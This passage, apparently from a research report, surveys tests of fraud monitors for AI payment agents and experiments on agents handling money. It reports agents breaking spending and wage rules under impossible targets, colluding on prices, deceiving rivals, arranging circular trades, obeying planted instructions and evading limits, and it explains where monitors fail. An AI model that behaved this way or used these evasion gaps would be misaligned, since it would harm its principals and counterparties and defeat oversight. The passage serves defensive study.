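### Baselines learned from staff

None of these ledgers recorded payments by AI agents. At the garden-tool company, normal activity came from six accountants who mostly worked from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. Those hours make up 45 of the 168 in a week, so an agent that bought evenly around the clock would make 73% of its purchases outside them. The audit rule for unusual hours would flag all of those purchases.

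An unsupervised detector would have similar trouble with an agent's first payments, which come from a new user and may be unusually small and only seconds apart. Once the agent makes most of the firm's payments, its habits become the norm, and an honest payment by an employee starts to look odd. Separate baselines for staff and agents would avoid both problems, but a new agent has no history to build one from. Researchers have begun to test detectors on simulated agent payments.

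Repeated improper payments are harder to detect. A person who steals usually does so in a small share of the payments they handle, so the thefts can stand out, but a faulty agent may make the same improper payment thousands of times. The distance-based detector scores a payment by its distance from the fifth most similar one, so six identical payments all score zero, the least suspicious score possible. An isolation forest can't separate identical payments however many cuts it makes, and an autoencoder learns to rebuild whatever it sees most often. A fixed rule for repeated payments of the same amount to the same supplier would flag the improper payments from the second one on. It would also flag honest repeat purchases at a fixed price, and to rule those out, someone would have to compare the payments with what the supplier had delivered.

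## Tests of monitors on simulated agent payments

Companies publish few records of what their agents pay for, and those records rarely show which payments were fraudulent. Researchers therefore test monitors by simulating agents' payments and planting frauds among them.

The most detailed of these tests comes from Gordon AI, which operates a payment service for agents. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) starts from a loss that security checks miss. A seller with the right web domain and payment address delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price. The seller passes any identity check because it is who it claims to be.

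### How the simulation works

A program generates sessions using parameters from Gordon AI's own records, which cover 1,068 settled payments and the prices of 1,647 services. Each session records a series of actions by one agent, with the agent's stated reasoning, the payment details and whether the payment settled. The test set has 3,000 sessions, and about a quarter of them contain an attack.

Srivastava and Paul took care that no simple threshold would separate fraud from honest business:

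- Each agent's spending limit is between 2.5 and 12 times its typical payment, so 5 cents can be too much for one agent and normal for another.
- Honest prices move. In clean sessions, 14.6% of purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quote, 4.8% cost more than 1.45 times, and the highest cost 2.1 times.
- Payments go wrong without anyone cheating. About 20% fail to settle, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries end in a double payment. Together, these rates double about 9% of payments by accident.

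If every dishonest price were higher than every honest one, a threshold between them would catch all the fraud and the test would measure nothing. The paper also checks that irrelevant features, such as session length, don't reveal any type of attack. In another check, the monitor ran with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its signal, and the test ranked the five versions correctly. These checks make it more likely that a low score reflects a hard problem rather than a faulty test.

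The real data behind the simulation is limited, however. The settled payments came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them, so the paper compares its simulated prices with the wider catalogue instead.

### Five levels of evidence

A monitor can look for fraud at five levels. At each level, some evidence is visible in a single payment, and some is visible only in the payment history.

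| Level | Evidence in one payment | Evidence in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | A planted instruction or a stated purpose | Repeated plans to evade a limit |
| Payment message | Amount, recipient and type of service | Rising amounts, structuring or unusual frequency |
| Payment rail | Whether the payment settled | Failure rates and delays |
| Counterparty | Whether the price and address are as expected | Price changes, reliability and age |
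| Principal | Whether the principal authorised this agent to do this | Total spending by all the principal's agents |

No company sees all five levels. A bank may see a payment but not the agent's reasoning, and the agent's operator may not know what the seller charges other buyers.

A check on a single payment can refuse the payment if information is missing, but a check that did the same for missing history would block every new agent. A seller can also distort the history by raising its prices slowly, so that each increase looks normal compared with the last.

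The levels also matter for fair scoring. If someone substitutes the payment address after the agent has decided to buy, the agent never sees the change. A monitor that reads only the agent's reasoning can't detect it, so the paper leaves such cases out of that monitor's score. Srivastava and Paul's detectors use mainly the first two levels. The simulation covers the counterparty only partly, and it includes the payment rail and the principal, but no detector scores those two.

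### What the monitor caught

The monitor combines the signals from all its detectors into one score. Srivastava and Paul set its thresholds using only clean sessions, so that it would send at most 10% of them to review and block about 1%. Using the combined score limits false alarms, because seven detectors that each flagged 10% of clean sessions would together flag 47%. Independent detectors would flag 52%, so these detectors' flags overlap only slightly more than they would by chance.

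The monitor flagged 6.5% of new clean sessions. Two repetitions with new agents and new thresholds gave 7.6% and 7.2%. The table shows the monitor's results on twenty types of attack in four families.

| Attack | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule violations** | | |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Unusually frequent payments | 37 | 11% |
| Purchase outside the agent's field | 32 | 3% |
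| Substituted recipient | 35 | 6% |
| Reused payment identifier | 23 | 96% |
| False identity | 31 | 100% |
| **Evasion through a series of permitted payments** | | |
| Gradually rising amounts | 26 | 89% |
| Structuring | 30 | 53% |
| Rotating recipients | 27 | 0% |
| Disguised services | 35 | 6% |
| **Fraud by a genuine seller** | | |
| Overcharge | 36 | 3% |
| Price discrimination | 34 | 6% |
| Invented fee | 37 | 0% |
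| Drip pricing (extra charges added in stages) | 40 | 43% |
| Charging again when the agent retries | 28 | 100% |
| Cheaper service delivered at full price | 25 | 4% |
| **Problems in the agent** | | |
| Obeying a planted instruction | 40 | 38% |
| Planning to evade a control | 29 | 72% |
| Payment that contradicts the stated purpose | 46 | 59% |
| Corrupted description of a tool | 26 | 35% |

The monitor did no better than chance on eight types, flagging them no more often than clean sessions. One of the eight, in which a seller delivers a cheaper service than the buyer paid for, was included as a control. None of the five levels shows this substitution, so the monitor was expected to miss it.

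Frequent payments may belong with these eight. The monitor flagged 4 of 37 such sessions, and it would flag at least that many in a random group of 37 clean sessions about 22% of the time. With around 30 sessions per type, the margin of error is ±19 percentage points, so the gap between structuring and drip pricing could also be due to chance.

The monitor scored perfectly on false identities because it only had to compare the identity an agent gave with the one the system had already authenticated, and the two never differ in clean sessions. The score shows that the check is in place, but the check required no inference.

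### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Srivastava and Paul ran garak, a security scanner for language models from the chip company NVIDIA, on the payment agents' reasoning. It recognised a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its rules, but detected none of the four problems in the agent. It gave a score of zero to a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment to stay under its limit, a practice called structuring. The scanner worked as designed, since an agent can plan structuring without a jailbreak.

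A language model acting as judge detected more, 26% on average, but also flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning. A set of patterns that Srivastava and Paul wrote specifically for payments detected 20% and raised no false alarms. The language model detected only 5% of payments that contradicted the agent's stated purpose, because its input included the purpose but not the payment.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low. In a separate test on 80 passages of legitimate reasoning, the patterns again raised none, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3.8%. The 758 passages in the main comparison also contained only 51 different texts.

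### Why overcharges pass and double charges don't

The simulated overcharges are 15 to 70% above the quote, and some honest prices fall in the same range. With a 10% review budget, the monitor's tolerance was 1.45 times the quote. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more overcharges would require refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate traffic.

The tolerance explains only part of the 3% detection rate. If the overcharges were spread evenly over their range, 45% would exceed the tolerance, yet the monitor flagged only one session in 36. A high price alone probably didn't raise the combined score enough to trigger a review.

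Double charges are much easier to detect because the monitor doesn't have to judge whether a price is reasonable. Each purchase the agent intends to make has its own identifier, separate from the payment's identifier. If the agent's software assigns the purchase identifiers correctly, the monitor can tell a double charge, where two payments share a purchase identifier, from an honest repeat order, even when the payments are otherwise identical. Identical payments confuse anomaly detectors.

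The same test flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice by accident, without being attacked, so it detects double payment rather than fraud. A principal would want to know about both accidental and fraudulent double payments, but would need other evidence before accusing the seller.

Overcharging is also easy to detect when the price is fixed. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested 12 models as buyers, with simulated sellers and real stablecoin payments. Requests to pay again and quotes above the list price caused 112 of the 141 successful scams. A program could have caught both by comparing each request with earlier receipts and each quote with the seller's price list. Firms could therefore gain more from insisting on fixed prices than from a better anomaly detector.

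The frauds a monitor can detect also depend on the payment rail. Unlike x402, a card checkout can attach the quote to an order before any money moves, and it lets a monitor compare the authorised amount with the final charge. Srivastava and Paul expect these features to make two of the undetected frauds detectable, but they had no card payments to test.

### Detection depends on the review budget

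Srivastava and Paul also refitted the payment-message detectors to different budgets. The last column of the table assumes that one session in a hundred is fraudulent and that the monitor uses its whole budget.

| Share of clean sessions the monitor may flag | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 21% |
| 5% | 44% | 8% |
| 10% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 69% | 3% |

Raising the budget from 5% to 10% doubles the false alarms and catches no more fraud. Raising it to 20% catches more, but then 29 of every 30 alerts are false. The detection rates are averages over very different attacks, so a company that mostly faces double charges would catch a far larger share of its fraud than one that mostly faces overcharges.

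### What reviews cost

The median payment in Gordon AI's records is $0.007, and 99% of payments are no more than about $0.25. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times the median payment. That assumption is low, because $1 pays for only 73 seconds of work at FinCEN's rate of $49 an hour.

At that price, monitoring test payments worth $18 cost about $130, mostly because reviewers had to examine the clean sessions the monitor flagged. (The paper's text gives the total as $138, but its table gives $130.27.) With a review cost of $0.10, the total would still be 1.3 times the value of the payments, and with a review cost of $5, it would be 33 times.

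Larger payments change the result. The next table keeps the $1 review and the monitor's error rates but varies the size of the payments.

| Median payment | Total cost divided by value of payments |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

These figures closely fit a simple formula, where m is the median payment in dollars:

cost / value of payments = 0.21 + 0.049 / m

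The second term is mainly the cost of reviews, which matters less as payments grow. The 0.21 is the loss from fraud the monitor misses, and this loss grows with the payments. The ratio falls to 1 at a median payment of about 6 cents, close to the paper's break-even point of near 5 cents.

This definition of breaking even is very generous, because a firm wouldn't spend $18 to protect $18 of payments that are mostly honest. The cost of reviews should be compared with the loss they prevent. At a precision of 21%, the best in the earlier table, $1 reviews break even only if they prevent an average loss of at least $4.80 per fraudulent session, which is the value of almost 700 median payments. For agents that make tiny purchases, the case against reviewing each payment is therefore even stronger than the paper suggests.

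The table overstates the cost for large payments because so many of the test sessions contained attacks or accidental losses. Srivastava and Paul describe a cost of 0.21 times the payments as an ordinary fraud operation, but few businesses could afford to lose a fifth of what they spend.

Such tiny payments are common on x402. Merit's *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) counts 13.5 million payments in 30 days, almost all for fractions of a cent.

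The $1 review is an assumption, and measured costs are scarce. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation? (2026)* also varies the cost of a review instead of using a market price. The time and tokens (word fragments) used by automated review are easier to measure. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery (2026)*, an AI reviewer investigated 330 business accounts. It averaged 175 seconds and about 740 written tokens per account, while the fixed rules and statistics that made the final decision took 21 milliseconds.

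At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 740 tokens cost 0.74 cents, slightly more than the median payment in Gordon AI's records. The true cost would be higher because the reviewer also has to read the account's records. An AI reviewer is much cheaper than a person, but it is still too expensive to examine every tiny payment and too slow to approve a card purchase within two seconds. Fixed rules are fast and cheap enough for both.

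### Reviewing agents instead of payments

Srivastava and Paul conclude that when payments are this small, a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day of $0.007 each, or $70 in total. One $1 review a day would cost 1.4% of its spending. If its supplier overcharges by 30%, about $16 of the $70 is excess, so a review that ends the overcharging pays for itself within two hours.

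Evidence also becomes clearer as it accumulates. In the hospital example, a small daily overcharge would show up only in the running total. A seller can distort its own price history over time, so Srivastava and Paul consider evidence about the counterparty the most promising addition to their monitor. A comparison with the seller's advertised price is harder to manipulate because the seller can't change that price for only one buyer.

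Grouping payments by agent is practical because every settled payment in Gordon AI's records identifies the agent, while only 0.47% identify the session. Grouping them by seller as well would help detect a seller that takes a little from each of a thousand agents, leaving little evidence in any one agent's payments.

How much evidence should trigger a review is still an open question. A firm that waits for strong evidence pays for fewer reviews but loses more money while it waits. It could set the trigger in dollars, for example by reviewing any agent or seller whose suspected excess reaches $5.

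### Larger payments and stolen authority

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested a monitor on larger payments. Ogunsusi, a fraud risk manager at American Express, started with 1,296,675 synthetic card payments, 7,506 of them fraudulent, then added 1,422 simulated AI agents and 12,317 simulated attacks involving them. Each agent had an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a list of permitted activities.

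The monitor combined a fraud model with fixed rules about what each agent may do. In a test on 259,335 payments, it rejected or sent to review 65.09% of the fraudulent ones, which accounted for 82.66% of the money in fraudulent payments. It also rejected or sent to review 1.03% of the legitimate payments, and it approved all the others.

About 27% of the escalated payments were fraudulent. At FinCEN's figure of $16.33 per review, reviewing escalated payments saves money if the average fraud stopped is worth more than about $61. The escalated frauds averaged roughly $690, so reviewing individual payments is worthwhile if reviewers can still stop the payments. The frauds the monitor approved averaged about $270. The monitor is better at catching large thefts, which reduces losses but gives thieves a reason to keep each payment small.

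The monitor's success against the simulated attacks depended on whether a fixed rule could recognise them. It rejected every payment that fell outside an agent's permitted activities or relied on misused delegation. It also sent 97.79% of abnormal behaviour to review and reviewed or rejected 99.6% of payments by impostors. But it approved 27.29% of payments by compromised agents, which still have valid credentials although an attacker controls them. To detect these payments, a monitor has to infer wrongdoing from behaviour, much as it does with a dishonest employee.

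Information about the agents improved fraud detection only slightly. With basic payment details alone, the fraud model had an F1 score of 52.1%. Adding the customer's past behaviour, such as how the amount compared with earlier spending, raised the score to 67.5%, and adding the agent's identity, trust score and spending limit raised it to 69.5%. The last gain was consistent over ten runs, but they all used the same simulated data. The gain may also depend on how the simulation assigned spending limits, since a payment that is large for its limit is often large for the customer too. Agent-specific information seems more useful for enforcing rules than for predicting fraud.

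The overall results are hard to interpret because the full system detected a smaller share of frauds, and flagged a larger share of legitimate payments, than a fraud model tested earlier in the same study. That model, which did not use the agents' information, detected 95% of frauds and flagged only about 0.3% of legitimate payments. A stricter threshold could explain the full system's lower detection, but it should also have reduced false alarms.

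One possible explanation is that the 1.03% includes simulated agent attacks on payments that the original data labelled legitimate. The test set would contain about 2,460 attacks, compared with about 2,660 escalated "legitimate" payments. If most of those attacks were counted as legitimate, the real false-positive rate could be far below 1%. The published counts for the earlier model add up to 261,186 payments instead of 259,335, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

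### Checking the steps before a payment

A monitor can also check whether an agent followed the required procedure. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 language models on 90,000 simulated tasks in a payment system, a quarter of which were purchases. The correct procedure for a purchase had ten handovers between agents, including a return to the user for confirmation. The test compared the handovers that took place with the required ones.

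Ten of the 18 models sometimes skipped the confirmation. Four of these had perfect scores on the usual measures, which are whether the task succeeded and whether the right agents took part. The fault was often rare, and GPT-4.1's published score implies that it skipped the confirmation in only four or five of its 1,250 purchases. Every hidden violation involved the same shortcut, so a rule that refuses any payment without a recorded confirmation would have stopped them all.

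Dividing the steps among separate roles can limit harm further. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this on general computer tasks rather than payments. Harmful actions succeeded in 98.3% of attempts without controls, 30.8% with divided roles, and 7.7% with divided roles and a sandbox. The full system also refused 11.1% of benign tasks.

### How far simulated results carry over

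The people who built these monitors also designed the attacks, which can make detection look easier than it is. *Gordon's acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, a description of a model tested on an earlier version of Gordon AI's benchmark, reports an F1 of 93% and no false alarms for the company's full monitor. In one of that version's 15 attacks, an agent looked up 15 services before making a single payment, while clean sessions averaged about one lookup per payment. The difference was 46 standard deviations, so almost any detector would have found it. In the newer version, honest and dishonest behaviour overlap, and the company's monitor did no better than chance on eight of twenty attacks.

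Failures in such a test are therefore more believable than successes. Srivastava and Paul had good reason to want a high score for detecting overcharges and couldn't get one. Another team might do better with the seller's price history, so their result doesn't show that overcharges are undetectable.

Simulated fraud can also be unintentionally too easy to detect. *PixSim (2026)*, a simulator of instant bank payments, includes accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. These accounts do almost nothing else, so a single feature, such as how often an account sends transfers, can identify most of them. The researchers removed such features from their detector and warn against using the simulator to test detection at the receiving end. They also found that false blocks rose by 5 to 14% when the mix of frauds changed after the detector was trained.

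*Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) compared real card data with the output of four programs that learn to imitate real payments. The output lost much of the timing that reveals fraud, such as several payments within minutes. On measures of timing and frequency, it differed from the real data 24 to 39 times as much as two halves of the real data differed from each other. A firm that used such output to set a limit on payments per hour could easily choose the wrong limit. Gordon AI's simulation follows hand-written rules, so it can include these patterns, but only those its designers thought of.

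Even real records may give a misleading picture of normal payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone can create x402 payments almost for free, and that nothing on the blockchain shows who controls them. A monitor trained on all x402 payments could therefore classify a seller's payments to itself as normal.

Finally, the simulated attackers in Gordon AI's benchmark don't learn from failure. A real seller who discovered that the tolerance was 1.45 times the quote could charge every buyer 1.4 times the quote. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) did include scripted callers who changed their approach after a refusal. Four AI banking agents handled only 49 to 65% of the cases safely, but that test measured the agents rather than a monitor watching them.

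## How agents behave with money in experiments

Testers planted the frauds in those simulated payments. Other researchers have given agents money and a goal, then recorded what the agents did without a script. Their results give a better idea of the behavior a monitor will encounter.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight language models 828 business decisions in five settings: managing a portfolio, quoting prices as a market maker, advising and lending to clients, setting wages, and pricing on an online platform. The models acted through software tools, so for most rules a program could check the actual trade or wage. The researchers varied the source of the pressure to break a rule. In some cases the user asked for the breach, in others a manager, client or competitor pushed for it, and in the rest the agent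 had only a performance goal.

All eight models broke rules, in anywhere from 8.5% of actions (GLM-5) to 40.6% (Qwen2.5-7B, a small model). Those totals include deception, discrimination and misuse of personal data. For explicit numerical rules alone, the same two models had the lowest and highest rates, 2.7% and 54.6%. The table shows the average rate across the eight models for four of the rules.

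| Rule | Nobody asks for a breach | The user asks | Someone else pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single risky investment | 38% | 0% | 24% |
| Minimum wage | 5% | 82% | 18% |
| Price ceiling during a shortage | 47% | 76% | 42% |
| Ban on following a competitor's inflated price | 3% | 16% | 0% |

The last row is the study's measure of collusion. When the user didn't ask for it, seven of the eight models never followed the competitor. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 25% of cases, but only when nobody pushed it. When the user did ask, the rates ranged from 0% for three models to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B.

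Ling, Han and Wang report that no model exceeded the investment limit when asked to, but GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it in 92% of cases when given only a target return. A filter that searches instructions for improper requests would miss those breaches. The minimum wage shows the opposite pattern, so spontaneous breaches aren't generally the greater danger. A fixed check that compares each trade or wage with its limit would catch both requested and spontaneous breaches.

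GLM-5's scores are also good partly because the rates leave out cases where the model did nothing. When users asked for an illegal wage, GLM-5 took no action 71% of the time, and 57% of the wages it did set were illegal.

In a longer test, agents made decisions over 30 periods while their target rose every ten periods. A control group kept the original target and never broke the rules. In the portfolio setting, all eight models stayed within the investment limit for the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and on average 87.5% of their trades broke the limit. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 exceeded it in 90 to 100% of decisions, up from 2% of single decisions without outside pressure. In the wage setting, the final target was 2,200 yuan a month and the legal minimum was 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in that phase, at rates between 47% and 100%,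 and three never did.

An impossible target can therefore push an agent to break rules, roughly as debt pushes an embezzler in Cressey's account. Seven of the eight models went from no breaches to at least 90% in a single step, so an auditor who waits for the breach rate to rise gradually would be too late. It would be better to check the target before the agent receives it, and to expect trouble if no permitted action can reach it. All eight models are well behind the best now available, so the exact rates matter less than this pattern.

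### Paying despite a concern

Agents can also lose money by doing what their users asked on a dishonest website. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites in 26 languages. They gave agents running on six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, ordinary errands on these sites, such as booking a rental or opening an investment account. Each site showed a warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over information, and the researchers counted the agent as deceived if it went on to do either.

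GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived in 11% of its episodes and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%, with the other four in between. The agents completed 94 to 100% of similar errands on legitimate sites, so they weren't simply bad at using websites.

Many of the deceived agents had noticed something wrong. One questioned a $150 deposit that would go to a private owner and wouldn't count towards the rent, then sent it. Another noted that withdrawing a 100-rouble bonus required a 200-rouble fee, then paid it. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), compared with 3 of 360 episodes (0.8%) where going ahead meant giving up credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for the model, the language and the position of the warning sign. They don't establish its cause, but developers may have trained models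 harder to protect passwords than to question fees.

Of 354 deceived agents that expressed a concern, 317 cited the user's request as grounds for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or private payees. Agents that stopped often read the same request as not covering the site's terms. These are only the agents' written explanations, and Wu and colleagues found no clear link between having an explicit budget and going ahead. Still, a mandate that lists only a budget would allow the $150 deposit, so it would need to restrict payees and extra fees as well.

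A monitor that read only the agent's messages would often have missed the concern too. In 164 of 220 deceived episodes where the agent had raised a specific risk and also written a message with its final action, the concern appeared only in its reasoning, so a firm that stores just the messages would have no record of it.

Adding a one-sentence reminder to the request that some websites are scams cut the rate at which agents were deceived by 24 percentage points across three of the models. It also cut the rate of completed errands on legitimate sites by 3 points. Whether the reminder helps overall depends on how often errands lead to scams. If one errand in 1,000 does, the reminder prevents about 0.24 scam payments per 1,000 errands and loses about 30 legitimate purchases, or 125 for each scam it stops. It may be well worth adding for a firm that buys from unknown shops, but probably not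 for one that reorders from approved suppliers.

### Inflating sales with a rival

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) examines a fraud that requires two firms. The AI company Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA simulated two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an agent that can trade with and write to the others. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents simply tried to maximise profit for 90 days.

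They then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. This was more than any of the models had achieved honestly. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two rivals sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with payment due in 90 days. Each would book $30,000 of revenue and end up with about the same coffee as before. Accountants call this a circular trade. In another version, the target was $8,000 of net income. The table shows, for each model that ran the rival, how many of three runs contained a circular trade at an inflated price.

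| Rival's model | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at purchase price | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused because the trade had "no real economic substance". The outcome depended on the second party, as segregation of duties assumes. A firm can choose the model that reviews its own agent's payments, but not the model its counterparty uses.

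Three-way matching wouldn't stop these trades, because the coffee arrives and the order, delivery and invoice agree. Two simpler tests would stop them, one that lists firms that both buy from and sell to each other, and one that compares prices with the market. GPT-6 Astra also explained the purpose of the trade in its message to the rival, so anyone reading the messages would have understood it.

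Each cell in the table covers three runs, too few to give precise rates. The instructions were also unusually permissive. Revenue was the only measure that counted, and the roasters could choose their own method. A board that writes such instructions arguably invites the result, though companies do set targets like this.

### Price agreements between sellers

A principal's buying agent may meet sellers that have colluded on prices, and its selling agent may draw it into an illegal price-fixing agreement.

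The survey *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which prices set by firms run by GPT-4 drifted above the competitive level without communication and came close to cartel prices once the firms could communicate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which used language models as both buyers and sellers, found significantly more collusion when sellers could exchange messages.

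The largest body of evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs. Typically, four agents start with $500 each, run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, and can email one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. The agents' instructions told them to run a profitable business and did not mention collusion or honesty.

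A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Of the emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Classifiers from two other companies gave figures of 11.5% and 10.4%. Roughly 2.6% of all emails, or about a fifth of the improper ones, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor run by Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water.

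The share of improper emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and it varied far more between versions from the same provider than between providers. A firm therefore can't rely on the provider's name or on tests of an earlier version to predict how a model will behave.

The effect of pressure was less clear here than in the tests with impossible targets. Agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending an improper email, though the association was weaker with the other two classifiers. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a large one. The strongest predictor was having recently received an improper email from a competitor. Agents that had received one had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back.

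Newer models have also colluded in Andon Labs' simulations. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

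Fable 5's written reasoning resembles the rationalisation in the fraud triangle. In one run, the model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

Agents sometimes break their agreements with each other. In a July 2026 run described by TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the agents $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that across the July runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one. Agents could complain to management, but every complaint got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened, so these runs can't show whether a working complaints channel would have restrained the agents.

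Li, Acquisti and colleagues checked whether agents kept their promises to transfer money or goods. Agents kept 57% of the promises they made in improper emails and 32% of those in ordinary ones. An auditor who finds a suspicious message should therefore look for a transfer soon after it.

### Agreement, tacit coordination and shared error

Three vendors that all charge $2.15 may have agreed on that price. They may instead have learned to follow one another's prices without communicating, which economists call tacit coordination. Or they may run on the same model and have made the same mistake about what customers will pay. The prices look the same in all three cases, but other records differ between them.

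| | Messages | Prices or payments | Test that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | One party proposes terms and another accepts | May look competitive if someone cheats | Read the messages, then check what the parties did |
| Tacit coordination | No proposal | Each agent's price responds to the others' | Change one agent's price in a simulation and see whether the rest follow |
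| Shared error | No proposal | The same mistake, with no response to the others | Run each agent alone and see whether it repeats the mistake |

An explicit agreement leaves the best evidence if the firm keeps the messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $2.14 would look like ordinary competition in the sales ledger, and only the messages reveal the price floor. Agents may also use channels that nobody knows to log. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to work in isolation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the number of agents on the board at roughly 1,200.

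Agents that coordinate tacitly leave no agreement for an investigator to find. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents kept prices above the competitive level when both were patient, meaning they weighted future profits almost as heavily as present ones. The increase was 22% for agents running on DeepSeek-R1 and 57% for those running on GPT-5-mini. Pairing agents that differed, for example in patience, weakened the effect, but pairing a smaller model with a larger one made little difference. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports that mixing models doesn't reliably disrupt collusion. Buying agents from several vendors therefore doesn't reliably prevent tacit coordination, just as it doesn't reliably prevent correlated errors.

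Researchers don't agree on where tacit coordination begins. Li, Acquisti and colleagues treat an agent that matches a competitor's price on its own initiative as competing normally, while Ling, Han and Wang treat raising a price to follow an inflated quote as a breach. The collusion rates they report therefore can't be compared, and a firm has to decide which definition its monitor should use.

Shared error can resemble either of the others. Suppose three purchasing agents all pay a supplier $170 for a $150 monitor because they read the same outdated price list. An investigator might suspect that they colluded with the supplier. If each agent still pays $170 when working alone, but pays $150 once it has the correct list, the outdated list is enough to explain the overpayment. Learning can go wrong in a similar way. *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when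 left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports on a Wharton study of price-fixing by trading agents in simulated markets, which the headline attributes to stupidity.

Intent is hard to establish even from an agent's reasoning. Li, Acquisti and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning behind 218 improper emails, but only 33 summaries confirmed an improper aim, mostly in cases of collusion. For emails with false factual claims, the main classifier found no confirmed intent in 131 cases. Some of those claims were presumably honest mistakes, and in other cases the summary may have omitted the intent. Classifying an email as collusion is therefore easier to defend than classifying one as a lie.

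### When agents know the rules or expect an audit

Warning an agent of an audit may change its behaviour even if the agent has nothing to lose. In the coffee simulation, adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, eliminated the trades at inflated prices. The agents then tried to meet the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost. In the double auctions, regulatory oversight also reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger.

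Warning agents about an auditor may affect whether they commit fraud but not whether they report it in others. This could explain the apparent conflict between these results and the earlier finding that warned agents were no more likely to report a cheating peer.

It's also unclear why the warning worked. The agent may have expected to be caught, or it may have inferred that its principal disapproved of such trades. The ban had the same effect without mentioning an audit, which favours the second explanation. To separate the two, researchers could compare agents that know a rule but expect no audit with agents that expect an audit but have no stated rule. If disapproval matters more, a firm can get most of the benefit from a clear mandate. If the prospect of detection matters more, agents may behave worse whenever they believe nobody is checking.

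Andon Labs' evaluation tentatively supports the more worrying reading. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends on how easily someone could detect it, since soft deception is harder to flag than outright fraud. The company cautions against reading much into one evaluation. The model may also have refused because its training covered insurance fraud more thoroughly.

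Agents also adapt to limits they know about. When the coffee simulation began to revalue stock at market prices, most of the inflated trades stopped, but two GPT-6 Astra agents defeated the new rule's purpose without breaking it, by trading at the highest price it accepted. Similarly, Indonesian officials under audit gave more jobs to relatives.

A monitor with a fixed threshold may not maintain its past detection rate. If a program flags any price more than $10 above a $100 list price, a supplier that knows this can charge $110 every time, so the program flags fewer prices while the losses continue.

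### Unannounced tests, undisclosed thresholds and outside confirmation

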